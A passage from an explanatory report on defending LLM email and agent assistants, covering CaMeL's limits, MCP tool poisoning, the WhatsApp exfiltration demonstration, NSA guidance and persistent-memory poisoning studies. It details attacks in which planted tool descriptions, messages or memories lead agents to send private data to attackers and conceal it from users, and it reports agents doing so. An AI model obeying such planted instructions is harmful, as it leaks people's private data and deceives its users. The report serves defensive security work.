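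CaMeL also reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. When they gave each agent its own instance of CaMeL, with no data policies, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The model has to write its program before it sees a tool's output, so it must anticipate what the output will look like, and stronger models are probably better at this. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

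CaMeL is also slow. In the *Agent-Sentry* tests it took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as two competing defences. An officer waiting for a reply would notice the delay, but it would be acceptable for an assistant that prepares drafts overnight. CaMeL may save some money on the quarantined model, which can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model because extracting a date is easier than writing a program. An organisation could run the quarantined model on its own computers, so that the company behind the planning model never receives the emails.

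The approach is less suited to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends it to these agents. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to write instructions for many situations that may never arise. Its programs averaged 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's answer. An attacker who controls what is on the screen may be able to influence many of those answers, and so choose among far more permitted paths.

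### When one protected agent instructs another

Giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

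The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the entry as data and kept it from their planning models. Then the coordinator put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added the email to its program. The agent sent the details even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

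Peters-Gill and colleagues give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a set of 949 attacks, the average success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, but the attacks weren't adapted to it, and the researchers caution against concluding that it is immune.

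ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. This research shows why the controls matter. A vendor gains little security by splitting its assistant into a reading agent and a sending agent if the reading agent can write the sending agent's instructions.

### What still gets through

CaMeL controls where information goes but doesn't check whether it is true. If the officer asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes the summary, and text hidden in the email can make it false. The interpreter would mark the summary as untrusted, but the officer would still have to decide whether to believe it. Meta's rule doesn't prevent false summaries either, and Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of injection. For a landlord, though, a summary that left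 out a report of a gas leak would be very serious.

An attacker can also choose the values in an action that the user wanted. Both of Randori's failures were of this kind. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's own evaluation had a similar failure, which Debenedetti and colleagues did not count among the attacks they meant to stop. Information-flow control cannot tell a tenant's genuine change of address from a forged one either, but it can hold every address that comes from an email until it is checked.

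CaMeL can still leak data if a policy is badly written. A policy might reasonably let anyone named on a tenancy read its record. If the violent former partner is still named on a joint tenancy, CaMeL will correctly apply that policy and let the address go to him. *SPA* notes that detailed policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison says that asking end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he struggles with them himself after two decades in the field.

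*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies CaMeL's trust in the initial prompt as a gap. CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so if an officer pastes a tenant's message into the chat box and asks for help with it, CaMeL trusts the tenant's words as if the officer had written them. A user can also ask for something that undoes the protection. When Garby and colleagues turned off the policy checks and gave CaMeL a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and an injection succeeded.

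Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking can miss leaks of secret data. When a step runs only if a secret meets some condition, CaMeL marks as secret any variable the step changes. If the program skips the step, the variable stays marked as public, although its unchanged value now reveals that the secret didn't meet the condition. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

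A stranger who writes to the housing association would struggle to use these leaks because he doesn't write the program, but they still make CaMeL's guarantee weaker than it looks. Garby and colleagues designed a language without such leaks and had a computer check the proof. The proof shows, roughly, that if two runs differ only in secret data, every public result is equally likely in both, leaving aside runs that never finish. It covers all programs in the language that contain no deliberate exceptions, but someone still has to label the data and write the checks correctly.

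### When a person has to approve

Most of these designs fall back on human approval when a rule can't determine whether to allow an action. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. Otherwise, a malicious email that led the agent to attempt an action could also lead it to treat the action as routine and skip approval.

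The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say high-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, should always wait for a person's approval. For the housing association, sending a reply that contains a tenant's address would belong on that list, since nobody can take it back.

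But people often approve requests without looking. In August 2026 Willison reported on an experiment that Anthropic had published, with 1,053 paid developers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says auto mode, its automatic alternative to constant approval requests, would have blocked 89% of those actions.

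Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default for most customers. The participants also knew they were in some kind of study, and may have cared less about the consequences than they would at work. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a deployer shouldn't rely on approval as its only safeguard. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. Auto mode may also conflict with the agencies' advice if it lets an AI model decide which actions need a person's approval.

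Even an attentive officer can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that an injection can hide stolen data in a reply using invisible characters. They also advise requiring approval even for messages to coworkers, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something or ignore an alert.

Approval probably works better when requests are rare and specific. If the association sends 300 replies a day and an officer has to approve each one, the officer will soon approve them without reading. If a policy lets through the replies that contain only the sender's own information and holds back the other 2%, the officer will have six to review each day. Each request could also include the reason the reply was held, such as an address from another person's record. The assistant can give that reason only if its code tracks where the address came from.

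### What a deployer can do with a bought assistant

None of the six patterns requires changing the model, so an association that builds on a model's API can use them all, but one that buys a finished assistant can't, because the vendor controls which model reads the email and what that model can do next. Willison similarly says that the patterns don't help people who combine tools from different suppliers, and that these people can stay safe only by avoiding the lethal trifecta.

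| Safeguard | Bought assistant | Assistant built on a model's API |
|---|---|---|
| Match privileges to each sender | Only if the vendor has built it in | Yes |
| Remove private data or outward communication | Yes, by not connecting a data source or by switching off a tool | Yes |
| Restrict recipients | Through the vendor's settings, or on the association's own mail server | Yes |
| Require an officer's approval | If the product offers it | Yes |
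| Use one of the six patterns, or CaMeL | No, only the vendor can | Yes, with enough skill |
| Write information-flow policies | Only if the vendor's design enforces them | Yes |

The association's mail server may be its most useful safeguard when it buys an assistant from a vendor. If the assistant's mail passes through that server, a rule there can hold any message to an address that isn't in the tenancy records, whatever the vendor's software does. The association can also give the assistant a login without access to bank details or the notes about violent former partners, since the assistant needs neither to reply about a dripping tap.

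Before signing, the association could ask the vendor whether the model that reads a stranger's email can also call tools. If it can, the association should ask what code checks each call and whether that code has a record of where the recipient's address came from. A vendor that uses one of these patterns should be able to answer easily.

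## What must a deployer do about connected tools?

A deployer has to decide which tools and versions its assistant may use and what permissions each tool gets, then keep checking that nothing has changed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for these connections, leaves most of this to the people who build and run the application. Whoever supplies a tool can put text into the model's context window, so every new connection gives another outsider a way to influence the model.

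### How a connection works

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's *Specification* (2025) distinguishes three parts. The *host* is the LLM application, such as the housing association's email assistant. A *server* is a program that offers tools and may run on the same computer as the host or on a supplier's. A *client* is the component inside the host that handles the connection to a server.

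Suppose the association's repairs contractor runs a server for booking visits. When the assistant's client asks what tools are available, the server replies with a list. One entry might look like this, slightly shortened:

```
{
  "name": "book_visit",
  "description": "Book a repair visit. Returns the date and time.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "address": { "type": "string" },
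      "problem": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The host copies this entry into the context window, next to the entries from every other connected server. An officer then asks the assistant to arrange a repair for the dripping tap. The model selects `book_visit` based on its description and generates a request with the tenant's address and the problem. The client sends the request to the contractor's server, which makes the booking and returns a line of text such as "Tuesday, 10 to 12". The host adds that line to the context window, and the model generates a reply giving the officer the appointment time.

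The contractor now has a tenant's address. It also wrote the tool's result and the tool's description, both of which went to the model. The description was in the context window before anyone asked for a repair.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can put instructions for the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, called this *tool poisoning* in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Its researchers made a tool that supposedly added two numbers but also took a third input, a "sidenote". The description included instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and a file that often holds credentials for other servers, and to pass both on as the sidenote. The agent in Cursor, a popular code editor, did so. Cursor asked the user for permission first, but its dialog box didn't show the key.

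A malicious tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Another version of the description included a claim that all emails had to go to a certain address "to prevent proxying issues". The agent then used a separate, trusted email tool to send everything to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that this breaks MCP's basic assumption that a tool can do harm only when it is called. Even a user who approves every call has no chance to approve the description's effect on the model.

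The MCP project tells developers to distrust the information an unknown server provides about its tools. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recounted a debate about annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how a tool behaves. Basil Hosmer had argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling them hints and leaving it up to each client how much weight to give them. But a host can hardly ignore a tool's description, because the model needs it to identify the tool's purpose.

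A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a *rug pull*. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and refuses the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. Pinning won't reveal a change in what the server does with the data it receives, since the description can stay the same.

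Attackers can give a malicious tool a familiar name, which ASD's ACSC and its partners call "squatting". The *Tools* (2026) page of the current Model Context Protocol specification recommends unique names only for tools on the same server, so two servers may both offer `send_email`. The project suggests that hosts add a prefix to tell the tools apart, but warns against using the server's own name because another server could share it. A security group at the project is working on how a server could prove its identity.

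A deployer can't yet take a tool's listing in a public registry as evidence that someone has checked it. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that OX Security tried to place a malicious test tool in 11 registries and succeeded in nine.

A trustworthy server can still return a poisoned result if it fetches text from strangers, as any tool that opens tenants' emails does. The result may also cause harm when combined with another feature. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a 2025 case involving Anthropic's server for the chat service Slack. An injection could make an agent post a link containing stolen data, and Slack would then fetch the link automatically, sending the data to the attacker's website.

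Finally, an attacker can steal an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. The MCP project revised its login rules in July 2026, partly because one client often connects to many servers, which makes it easier for an attacker to trick the client into confusing one login service with another. According to the project's account (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients must now check which service a login response came from, and credentials from one service no longer work with another.

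The same revision can also create a smaller risk, because a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, is now supposed to give the model an identifier to pass back later. If the server doesn't check who is calling, the identifier works like an access token, and an attacker could use prompt injection to try to leak it from the context window. The project advises making these identifiers hard to guess and limiting how long they last.

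### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combines several of these attacks. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server that offered a fact-of-the-day tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the attacker's server replaced the description the second time the server started.

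The new description included instructions for the agent to change the recipient of every WhatsApp message it sent to a particular phone number, supposedly a proxy. The agent also had to include the contents of any chats it had listed earlier, supposedly to prove the user's identity, and not mention any of this to the user. The next time the user sent a message through Cursor, the agent sent the chat history to the attacker.

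WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent the attack, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages and sent them from the user's own account. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because the agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool and the server only had to supply a description.

Cursor did ask the user to confirm the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like just the word "Hi". The attacker had put a long run of spaces after it, which pushed the stolen chats past the right-hand edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

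Two days later the researchers added an attack that needed no malicious server. They sent the victim a WhatsApp message, which reached the agent in a tool result when it listed recent chats. The attack failed with their original wording. It worked after they began the message with punctuation that imitated the end of a message record, so that the rest no longer looked like part of a message, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts. They suspected that tool results are harder to exploit than tool descriptions because developers train models to give tool output less authority.

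Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, reported no success rates, so its demonstration doesn't show how often they would work. Models have also become harder to fool since April 2025. But Cursor failed in two ways that didn't depend on the model. It accepted a changed tool description without telling the user, and its dialog hid most of the message. A vendor can fix both with ordinary code, and a deployer can test for both before buying. For example, the deployer could connect a dummy tool, change its description overnight and see whether the product reacts.

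### NSA's information sheet

In May 2026 the NSA published a review of MCP, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In the press release, the NSA (2026) said that the recommendations were for organisations adopting MCP "in high-stakes or production environments". The review is part of the NSA's work for defence and national security systems, but the agency permits wide sharing.

The NSA sorts the weaknesses into eight groups, several of which come from what MCP leaves optional. Many implementations have no *access control* to check who is connecting, and those that do often can't separate permission to read a record from permission to delete it. *Tokens and sessions* are a weakness because MCP doesn't require credentials to expire. *Approval workflows* are poor because a server can often gain new abilities after a user approves it, without needing approval again. *Audit logs* are often missing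 or not detailed enough to reconstruct an incident.

Other weaknesses come from how developers and models handle data. Programs often accept *serialised data*, meaning data packed into text for transmission, without checking whether it contains code or instructions. *Misconfiguration* is common because developers can deploy free software quickly without understanding it. In a hypothetical example from NSA, someone reuses a weather tool to handle sensitive information about people at a location. *Inconsistent behaviour* means that two agents may interpret the same request differently because of earlier messages, which an attacker can prepare. *Denial of service* means overloading a server with requests, including legitimate but very complicated ones.

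NSA also gives real examples, including the WhatsApp demonstration. In another, users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave it blanket access to their projects, so a malicious tool could copy text from a private project into a public one. In a third, a program for testing MCP servers let crafted messages run commands on the tester's computer until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

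The July revision of MCP addresses some of these complaints. It removes protocol-level sessions, so an attacker can no longer hijack one. The NSA had also objected that servers could make requests of clients, reversing the usual arrangement. A server may now do so only while it is handling a request from that client, and the project is phasing out the feature that lets servers use the host's model. However, the current specification still allows servers that don't authenticate their callers.

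The NSA makes nine recommendations. It notes that some "target developers building MCP client or server implementations" but doesn't say which, so the second column below is based on the wording of each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Whom NSA addresses | What the association could do with a bought assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported projects and review their code | Organisations | Ask the vendor which servers the product uses and who maintains them |
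| Keep sensitive and public tools apart, and filter outgoing connections | Organisations | Refuse to connect public tools to an assistant that can open tenancy records |
| Check every input to a tool | Nobody by name, though it is mostly developers' work | Ask the vendor how it does this |
| Run tools in sandboxes with minimal access | Nobody by name | Limit the logins it issues, and isolate any server on its own computers |
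| Sign messages and make them expire | Nobody by name, though it is mostly developers' work | Ask the vendor |
| Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step | Nobody by name | Ask the vendor |
| Log every call, with its inputs and the identities involved | Nobody directly, though developers should help security teams spot suspicious patterns | Put access to the logs in the contract |
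| Keep an inventory, and track and patch flaws | Organisations | Keep its own list and follow the vendor's security notices |
| Scan the network for unknown or unprotected servers | Organisations and their security teams | Do this itself or pay a specialist |

NSA says that organisations can do most of this with standard measures such as proxies and firewalls, which is true if they run the connections themselves. But if the vendor hosts the assistant, traffic between the assistant and the contractor's server may never cross the association's network, leaving it nowhere to put a proxy.

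Signing also offers limited protection against tool poisoning. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The attacker in the WhatsApp demonstration ran the server, so they could have signed the malicious description.

### How a minor tool inherits an agent's powers

The purchasing agent scenario in the May 2026 joint guidance shows why a deployer can't judge a tool by its own permissions. In it, the organisation reviews the agent's access to finance systems, email and contracts only at deployment, and other agents gradually start relying on the agent's output.

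Suppose the "low-risk tool" that the attacker compromises, which ASD's ACSC and its partners don't specify, is a currency converter. It can't open a contract or pay an invoice, but it can return an exchange rate along with an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details and approve the latest bill. The agent has permission to do both, and the finance system accepts the requests because they come from the agent. The other agents then treat the altered contract as genuine.

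If the agent's tools have permissions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, an attacker who controls only tool *i* can therefore try to use

*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ

instead of just *P*ᵢ. Adding a powerful tool makes every other tool connected to the same agent more dangerous. For the housing association, the time to review the contractor's booking server again is when it gives the assistant access to the tenancy records, even if the booking server hasn't changed.

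The agencies recommend several controls, including an *approved list* of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. The list keeps out look-alike tools and unreviewed updates. Naming the version matters because even a tool built in good faith can have serious flaws. For example, a WhatsApp server before version 0.2.1 let any other program under the same user account send messages and read private files, according to *CVE-2026-46555* in OSV, a public database of software flaws. A list that approved the server by name alone would have allowed those older versions. The list offers less protection against a hosted tool, because its supplier can change it at any time.

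A *registry of components* lists what the organisation is running. It doesn't stop an attack, but if the converter's maker announced a breach, the organisation could look up which agents used the converter and disconnect them the same day.

The agencies also want developers to give each agent a *separate identity*, with its own cryptographic keys, and to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on a trusted list. This prevents one agent from posing as another and makes it possible to tell from the log which agent acted. If the housing assistant used an officer's login, nobody could later tell its actions from hers. A separate identity wouldn't have protected the purchasing organisation, however, because the attacker worked through the genuine agent.

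*Short-lived credentials* expire when the job is done. The agencies recommend them in place of permanent passwords and keys, and want agents to obtain fresh ones for each high-impact action. If a poisoned tool description got an agent to reveal a key, as in Invariant Labs' first experiment, the attacker might have minutes to use it instead of months. Short-lived credentials don't help against an attacker who acts before the job is done.

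*Permission checks at every call* address the organisation's mistake of reviewing access only once. A central service decides whether to allow each request. If it checks only whether this agent may approve payments, it will allow the attacker's payment too. It would also have to check the particular payment, for example whether the invoice matches an order and whether the supplier's bank details have just changed.

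*Validation of tool responses* would probably have worked best here. A currency converter should return a number, so ordinary code can reject anything else before the model receives it. MCP lets a server declare the format of its results, and the MCP project recommends that clients check results before passing them to the model. But a malicious server can declare any format, so the host should set its own. The method is much weaker for tools that have to return free text, because a format check can't distinguish an honest email about a tap from a dishonest one.

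The agencies recommend separate identities to developers, and approved lists and component registries to both developers and vendors. They recommend checks at every call and validation of responses to vendors and deployers. A deployer that adds its own tools to a bought assistant should probably follow all of this advice, since nobody else will have vetted the combination.

### Who should fix an insecure default?

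The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project set out principles of consent and tool safety in its 2025 specification but conceded that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A 2026 draft kept that sentence. The point is hard to dispute technically, because a protocol defines the messages between programs and can't control what a dialog box displays or whether the user reads it.

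The sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" in the principles is not a formal requirement, because under the specification's conventions "must" creates one only in capital letters. In the current list of security considerations, servers MUST check inputs and clean up their outputs, while clients only SHOULD show the user what they are about to send. The list's firm duties therefore fall on servers, including any that an attacker runs.

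Responsibility is most disputed for STDIO, the method by which a host connects to a server on the same computer. The host starts the server by running a command from a configuration file, so an outsider who can get text into that file can choose the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX Security's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, where developers could configure their own STDIO server. They concluded that the problem came from the design of the official software kits rather than "a one-off coding mistake".

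OX Security ran commands on six companies' live services and, in April 2026, reported serious flaws in ten products. In one of them, the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run commands on a user's computer without the user clicking anything. OX Security also estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, but that figure is much less certain than the six successful attacks, because a server is at risk only if an outsider's text can reach the commands it runs.

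OX Security says it repeatedly asked Anthropic for a fix at the source, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". In OX Security's account, Anthropic considers the STDIO design a secure default and holds the developers who use it responsible for cleaning up input. MCPProxy (2026), the blog of a company that makes an MCP security tool, calls this technically correct in a narrow sense, because a host has to run a command to start a program and replacing STDIO would break hundreds of existing servers. MCPProxy adds that the updated guidance now warns developers that they need to trust both the program and the source of its configuration, and recommends web-based connections where security matters more.

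The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It accepts reports of flaws in the specification and official software development kits, such as ways to bypass a login. But a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kits aren't designed to protect the host from it. Deployers who run local servers with reduced access have to enforce that isolation themselves.

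The researchers reply that leaving the problem to each developer doesn't work. When they published, only three of the ten products had a patch. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* emphasizes the case of Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers had filtered input, much as Anthropic expects, but OX Security got past the filter. OX Security wants the official kits to run only commands on an approved list, or only programs declared in advance in a manifest. Either change, made once in the kits, would protect every product built on them.

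OX Security's own findings count against the simpler of its two proposals, an approved list of commands. Another of the ten products, Upsonic, already had such a list, but attackers could get round it by passing harmful settings to a permitted command that launches software packages. A manifest that fixed the whole command would be harder to evade, though developers who let users add their own servers would find it restrictive.

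Even so, the researchers have the better argument about defaults. In their 2023 guidelines, the agencies ask suppliers to make the most secure setting the default. A restriction that developers could deliberately switch off would follow that advice without abolishing STDIO. Losing compatibility is a real drawback, but the MCP project accepted it in July 2026, when it broke existing software by removing sessions to make servers easier to run at scale.

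Responsibility can also lapse when nobody maintains a tool. Embrace The Red notes that Anthropic no longer maintained the Slack server with the link problem, so its users couldn't count on Anthropic for a fix. The notice on the MCP project's reference servers, reproduced on Glama's *Security Policy* page, describes them as educational examples and excludes them from vulnerability reports. That is reasonable for sample code. But the NSA found that many popular servers no longer had active maintainers, and a deployer may not know that its vendor has built a product on one.

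Some tool makers limit their responsibility. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a tool that connects agents to Vault, which stores an organisation's passwords and keys. The document excludes the "inherent vulnerabilities" of AI models, presumably including prompt injection, from the threats it considers. This is understandable, since HashiCorp can't repair someone else's model, but it leaves the deployer to make sure that an agent compromised by prompt injection can't get a password from Vault that it shouldn't have.

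NSA prefers a local server for private data, because less information leaves the organisation. But a local server used over STDIO may have the same access to the computer as the person who started it. An association that built its own assistant could instead run the server on a separate machine it controls, with access to one database and no route to the internet.

An association that buys its assistant can't rearrange the servers, so it has to agree on repairs with the vendor before it signs the contract. It could ask the vendor to list every server in the product, including those that other people wrote, and to commit to fixing or disconnecting any faulty server within a set number of days. If the vendor won't accept responsibility for a server it ships, the association should ask to have that server switched off.

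## What must a deployer do about persistent memory?

A deployer has to control who can add to an assistant's persistent memory, and limit what the assistant can do with a memory later. In experiments published in 2026, one email or document was often enough to plant a memory that changed an assistant's behaviour in later sessions. Filters miss many of these memories because a false statement can look just like a true one. Government agencies recognise the danger but give deployers little specific advice about it.

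### How an assistant remembers

Persistent memory can take several forms:

- *Saved facts* are short entries about people or work, such as a tenant's need for large print.
- *Conversation summaries* condense a session when it ends or becomes too long for the context window.
- *Records of past tasks* describe what the agent did and how it turned out. The application searches them when a similar task comes up.
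- *Instruction files* contain procedures that the agent reloads and follows. Some agents write their own after finishing a task.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) consider stored procedures a higher-impact target than other kinds of memory because they directly control what the agent does.

Dash and colleagues describe four ways text can get into an agent's memory. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, the developer may give it standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, the application may summarise a session, or the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure. Only the first requires an explicit command. An attacker can exploit summarisation by repeating a false claim in several places, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

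Some applications load every memory at the start of a session, while others search for the ones most similar to the current request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this kind of search ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy. An attacker who can guess what users will ask can word a planted memory to match those requests.

A planted memory does harm only if the application stores it, retrieves it and then acts on it:

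P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

The attacker only has to act in the first step. After that, ordinary users trigger the attack through routine requests, so one email may have hundreds of chances to work. If several people share a memory store, a memory planted in one person's session can also appear in another's. The housing association's officers share an inbox and an assistant, so an email that one officer opens could affect letters that all of them send.

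### How often planted memories work

Early research assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. AgentPoison (2024) relied on direct access to an agent's memory to plant examples that became active when a request contained a particular trigger. MINJA (2025) got an agent to store malicious reasoning just by sending it queries. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that an outsider normally can't access the memory directly or send the agent queries. That is fair for a private email assistant, but anyone can send queries to a public chatbot.

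The main experiments of 2026 assumed an outsider who could only leave text where the assistant would read it.

| Study | Where the attacker put the text | How often the assistant stored it | How often it changed later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user shared | 5.5% to 99.8%, depending on the model, the goal and the memory system | 3% to 74% of related requests, counting failures to store it |
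| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | 98% on average | About 60% on average |
| Dash and colleagues | Web pages, emails, files and tool results | 34% for one agent, 67% for another | 17% and 65% of the cases in which the agent had stored it |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | 61% to 99%, depending on the memory system | At least once in 15% to 46% of runs |

The last column can't rank the attacks, because each team divided by something different.

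In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used one LLM to write attack texts and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that would work with many documents and many false memories. One such memory is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They tested 700 combinations of document and goal on six models.

In tests of models that save their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored planted memories meant to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user 99.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64.2% of the time. For memories meant to change what an agent did, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a setup like Claude's or Gemini's, so part of the difference came from the surrounding software.

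Claude was less resistant once a memory had been planted. When a request was related to a planted memory about actions, the application retrieved the memory at least 94% of the time on every model. Claude then acted on it in 60% of cases, and the other models did so in 79% to 89%. When the request was unrelated, the application retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time. An attacker is therefore most likely to succeed with a memory about something users often ask for, such as sending a letter.

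Torres and colleagues tested an assistant much like the housing association's. It monitored an office worker's inbox and remembered contacts, deadlines and meetings from a simulated week. In one attack, an email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the assistant later sent that colleague's mail to the attacker. They ran 16 attacks on five memory systems with four models, most of them small or cheap.

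An agent's design can matter as much as its model. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The overall attack success rate was about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying the rates of storage and later use for each type of attack and averaging the results. In many of the tests, the researchers labeled the malicious text as outside data, so a real deployment could do better or worse.

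*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through long series of tasks. Optimising the poisoned text for each memory system raised the share of runs in which the attack worked at least once to between 30% and 71%. The attack worked less often if the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. Letta then never followed the planted instruction. Memora followed it in only 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs, because each run included many tasks.

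They also found that planted memories spread. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, which becomes a second copy. In the A-MEM system, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the optimised text included a copy made after the original attack. Deleting the first entry would have left those copies in place.

### Attacks on commercial assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. It planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi, so the weakness exists in products people use. These figures don't show how often a new attack would work, because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments.

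Outsiders have also exploited persistent memory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memories for profit. For instance, a marketing page might add a memory that the user prefers a certain brand. Dash and colleagues list further cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock. These examples don't show how common the practice is, and victims might never notice it because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

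### Why filters miss false memories

A filter for prompt injection looks for instructions to the model, but a planted memory may contain none. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering a password at a certain website as standard procedure. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters they tested, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers and 43% of those without. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks didn't help much.

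Torres and colleagues found a larger gap when they asked ChatGPT to look for injections. It detected 85% of their attacks when the emails contained direct orders and 6% when the same attacks used polite requests or false facts.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested false memories that contained no instructions, only plain statements, such as that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the real number is 20. They made up 1.2% of the stored memories but cut the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections rejected none of the 360 false memories, because it would have needed the correct information already to recognise one. A filter for the housing association would have the same problem with an email giving a tenant's new phone number.

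Instructions to the model can help against cruder attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine a warning against saving memories from outside documents. When attacks aimed to change the assistant's conversation or beliefs, the warning reduced storage of planted memories on GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 15.2%. The adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi K2.6, while Claude and Gemini stored none of the planted memories. A deployer can't assume that a warning that works on one model will still work after the vendor switches to another.

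### Judging a memory by its source

If the wording of a memory can't show whether it is true, its source at least gives some indication. Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that considers both. One version has an LLM score each proposed memory, then calculates its vulnerability as

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*),

where *t* is the type of memory and *o* is how identifiable and trusted its origin is. It rejects anything with *V* of 0.6 or more, or with too little apparent use. An instruction has *t* = 1 and an untrusted email has *o* = 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 and the system rejects it. But contact information has *t* = 0.1. A stranger's email with a false address for a tenant would score only 0.08, and the system would save it if the address seemed useful. This probably helps explain why that version still let through most attacks.

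The strictest version includes more checks, such as whether a memory could do harm and whether it contradicts others. With three of the models, it cut the share of attacks stored to 15% on average, but the small Llama model still stored 77%. Adding a second check at retrieval brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12%, or 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. These are good results, but Torres and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks.

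Karunanidhi's system, Aegis, instead ranks memories from untrusted sources lower in searches. Each memory's score adds points for similarity to the request and for a trusted source. In the released version, a trusted source could make up for a similarity disadvantage of at most 0.175, but the attacker gained 0.32 in similarity just by wording the false memory like the expected question. The defence therefore made no measurable difference. This result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own firm makes.

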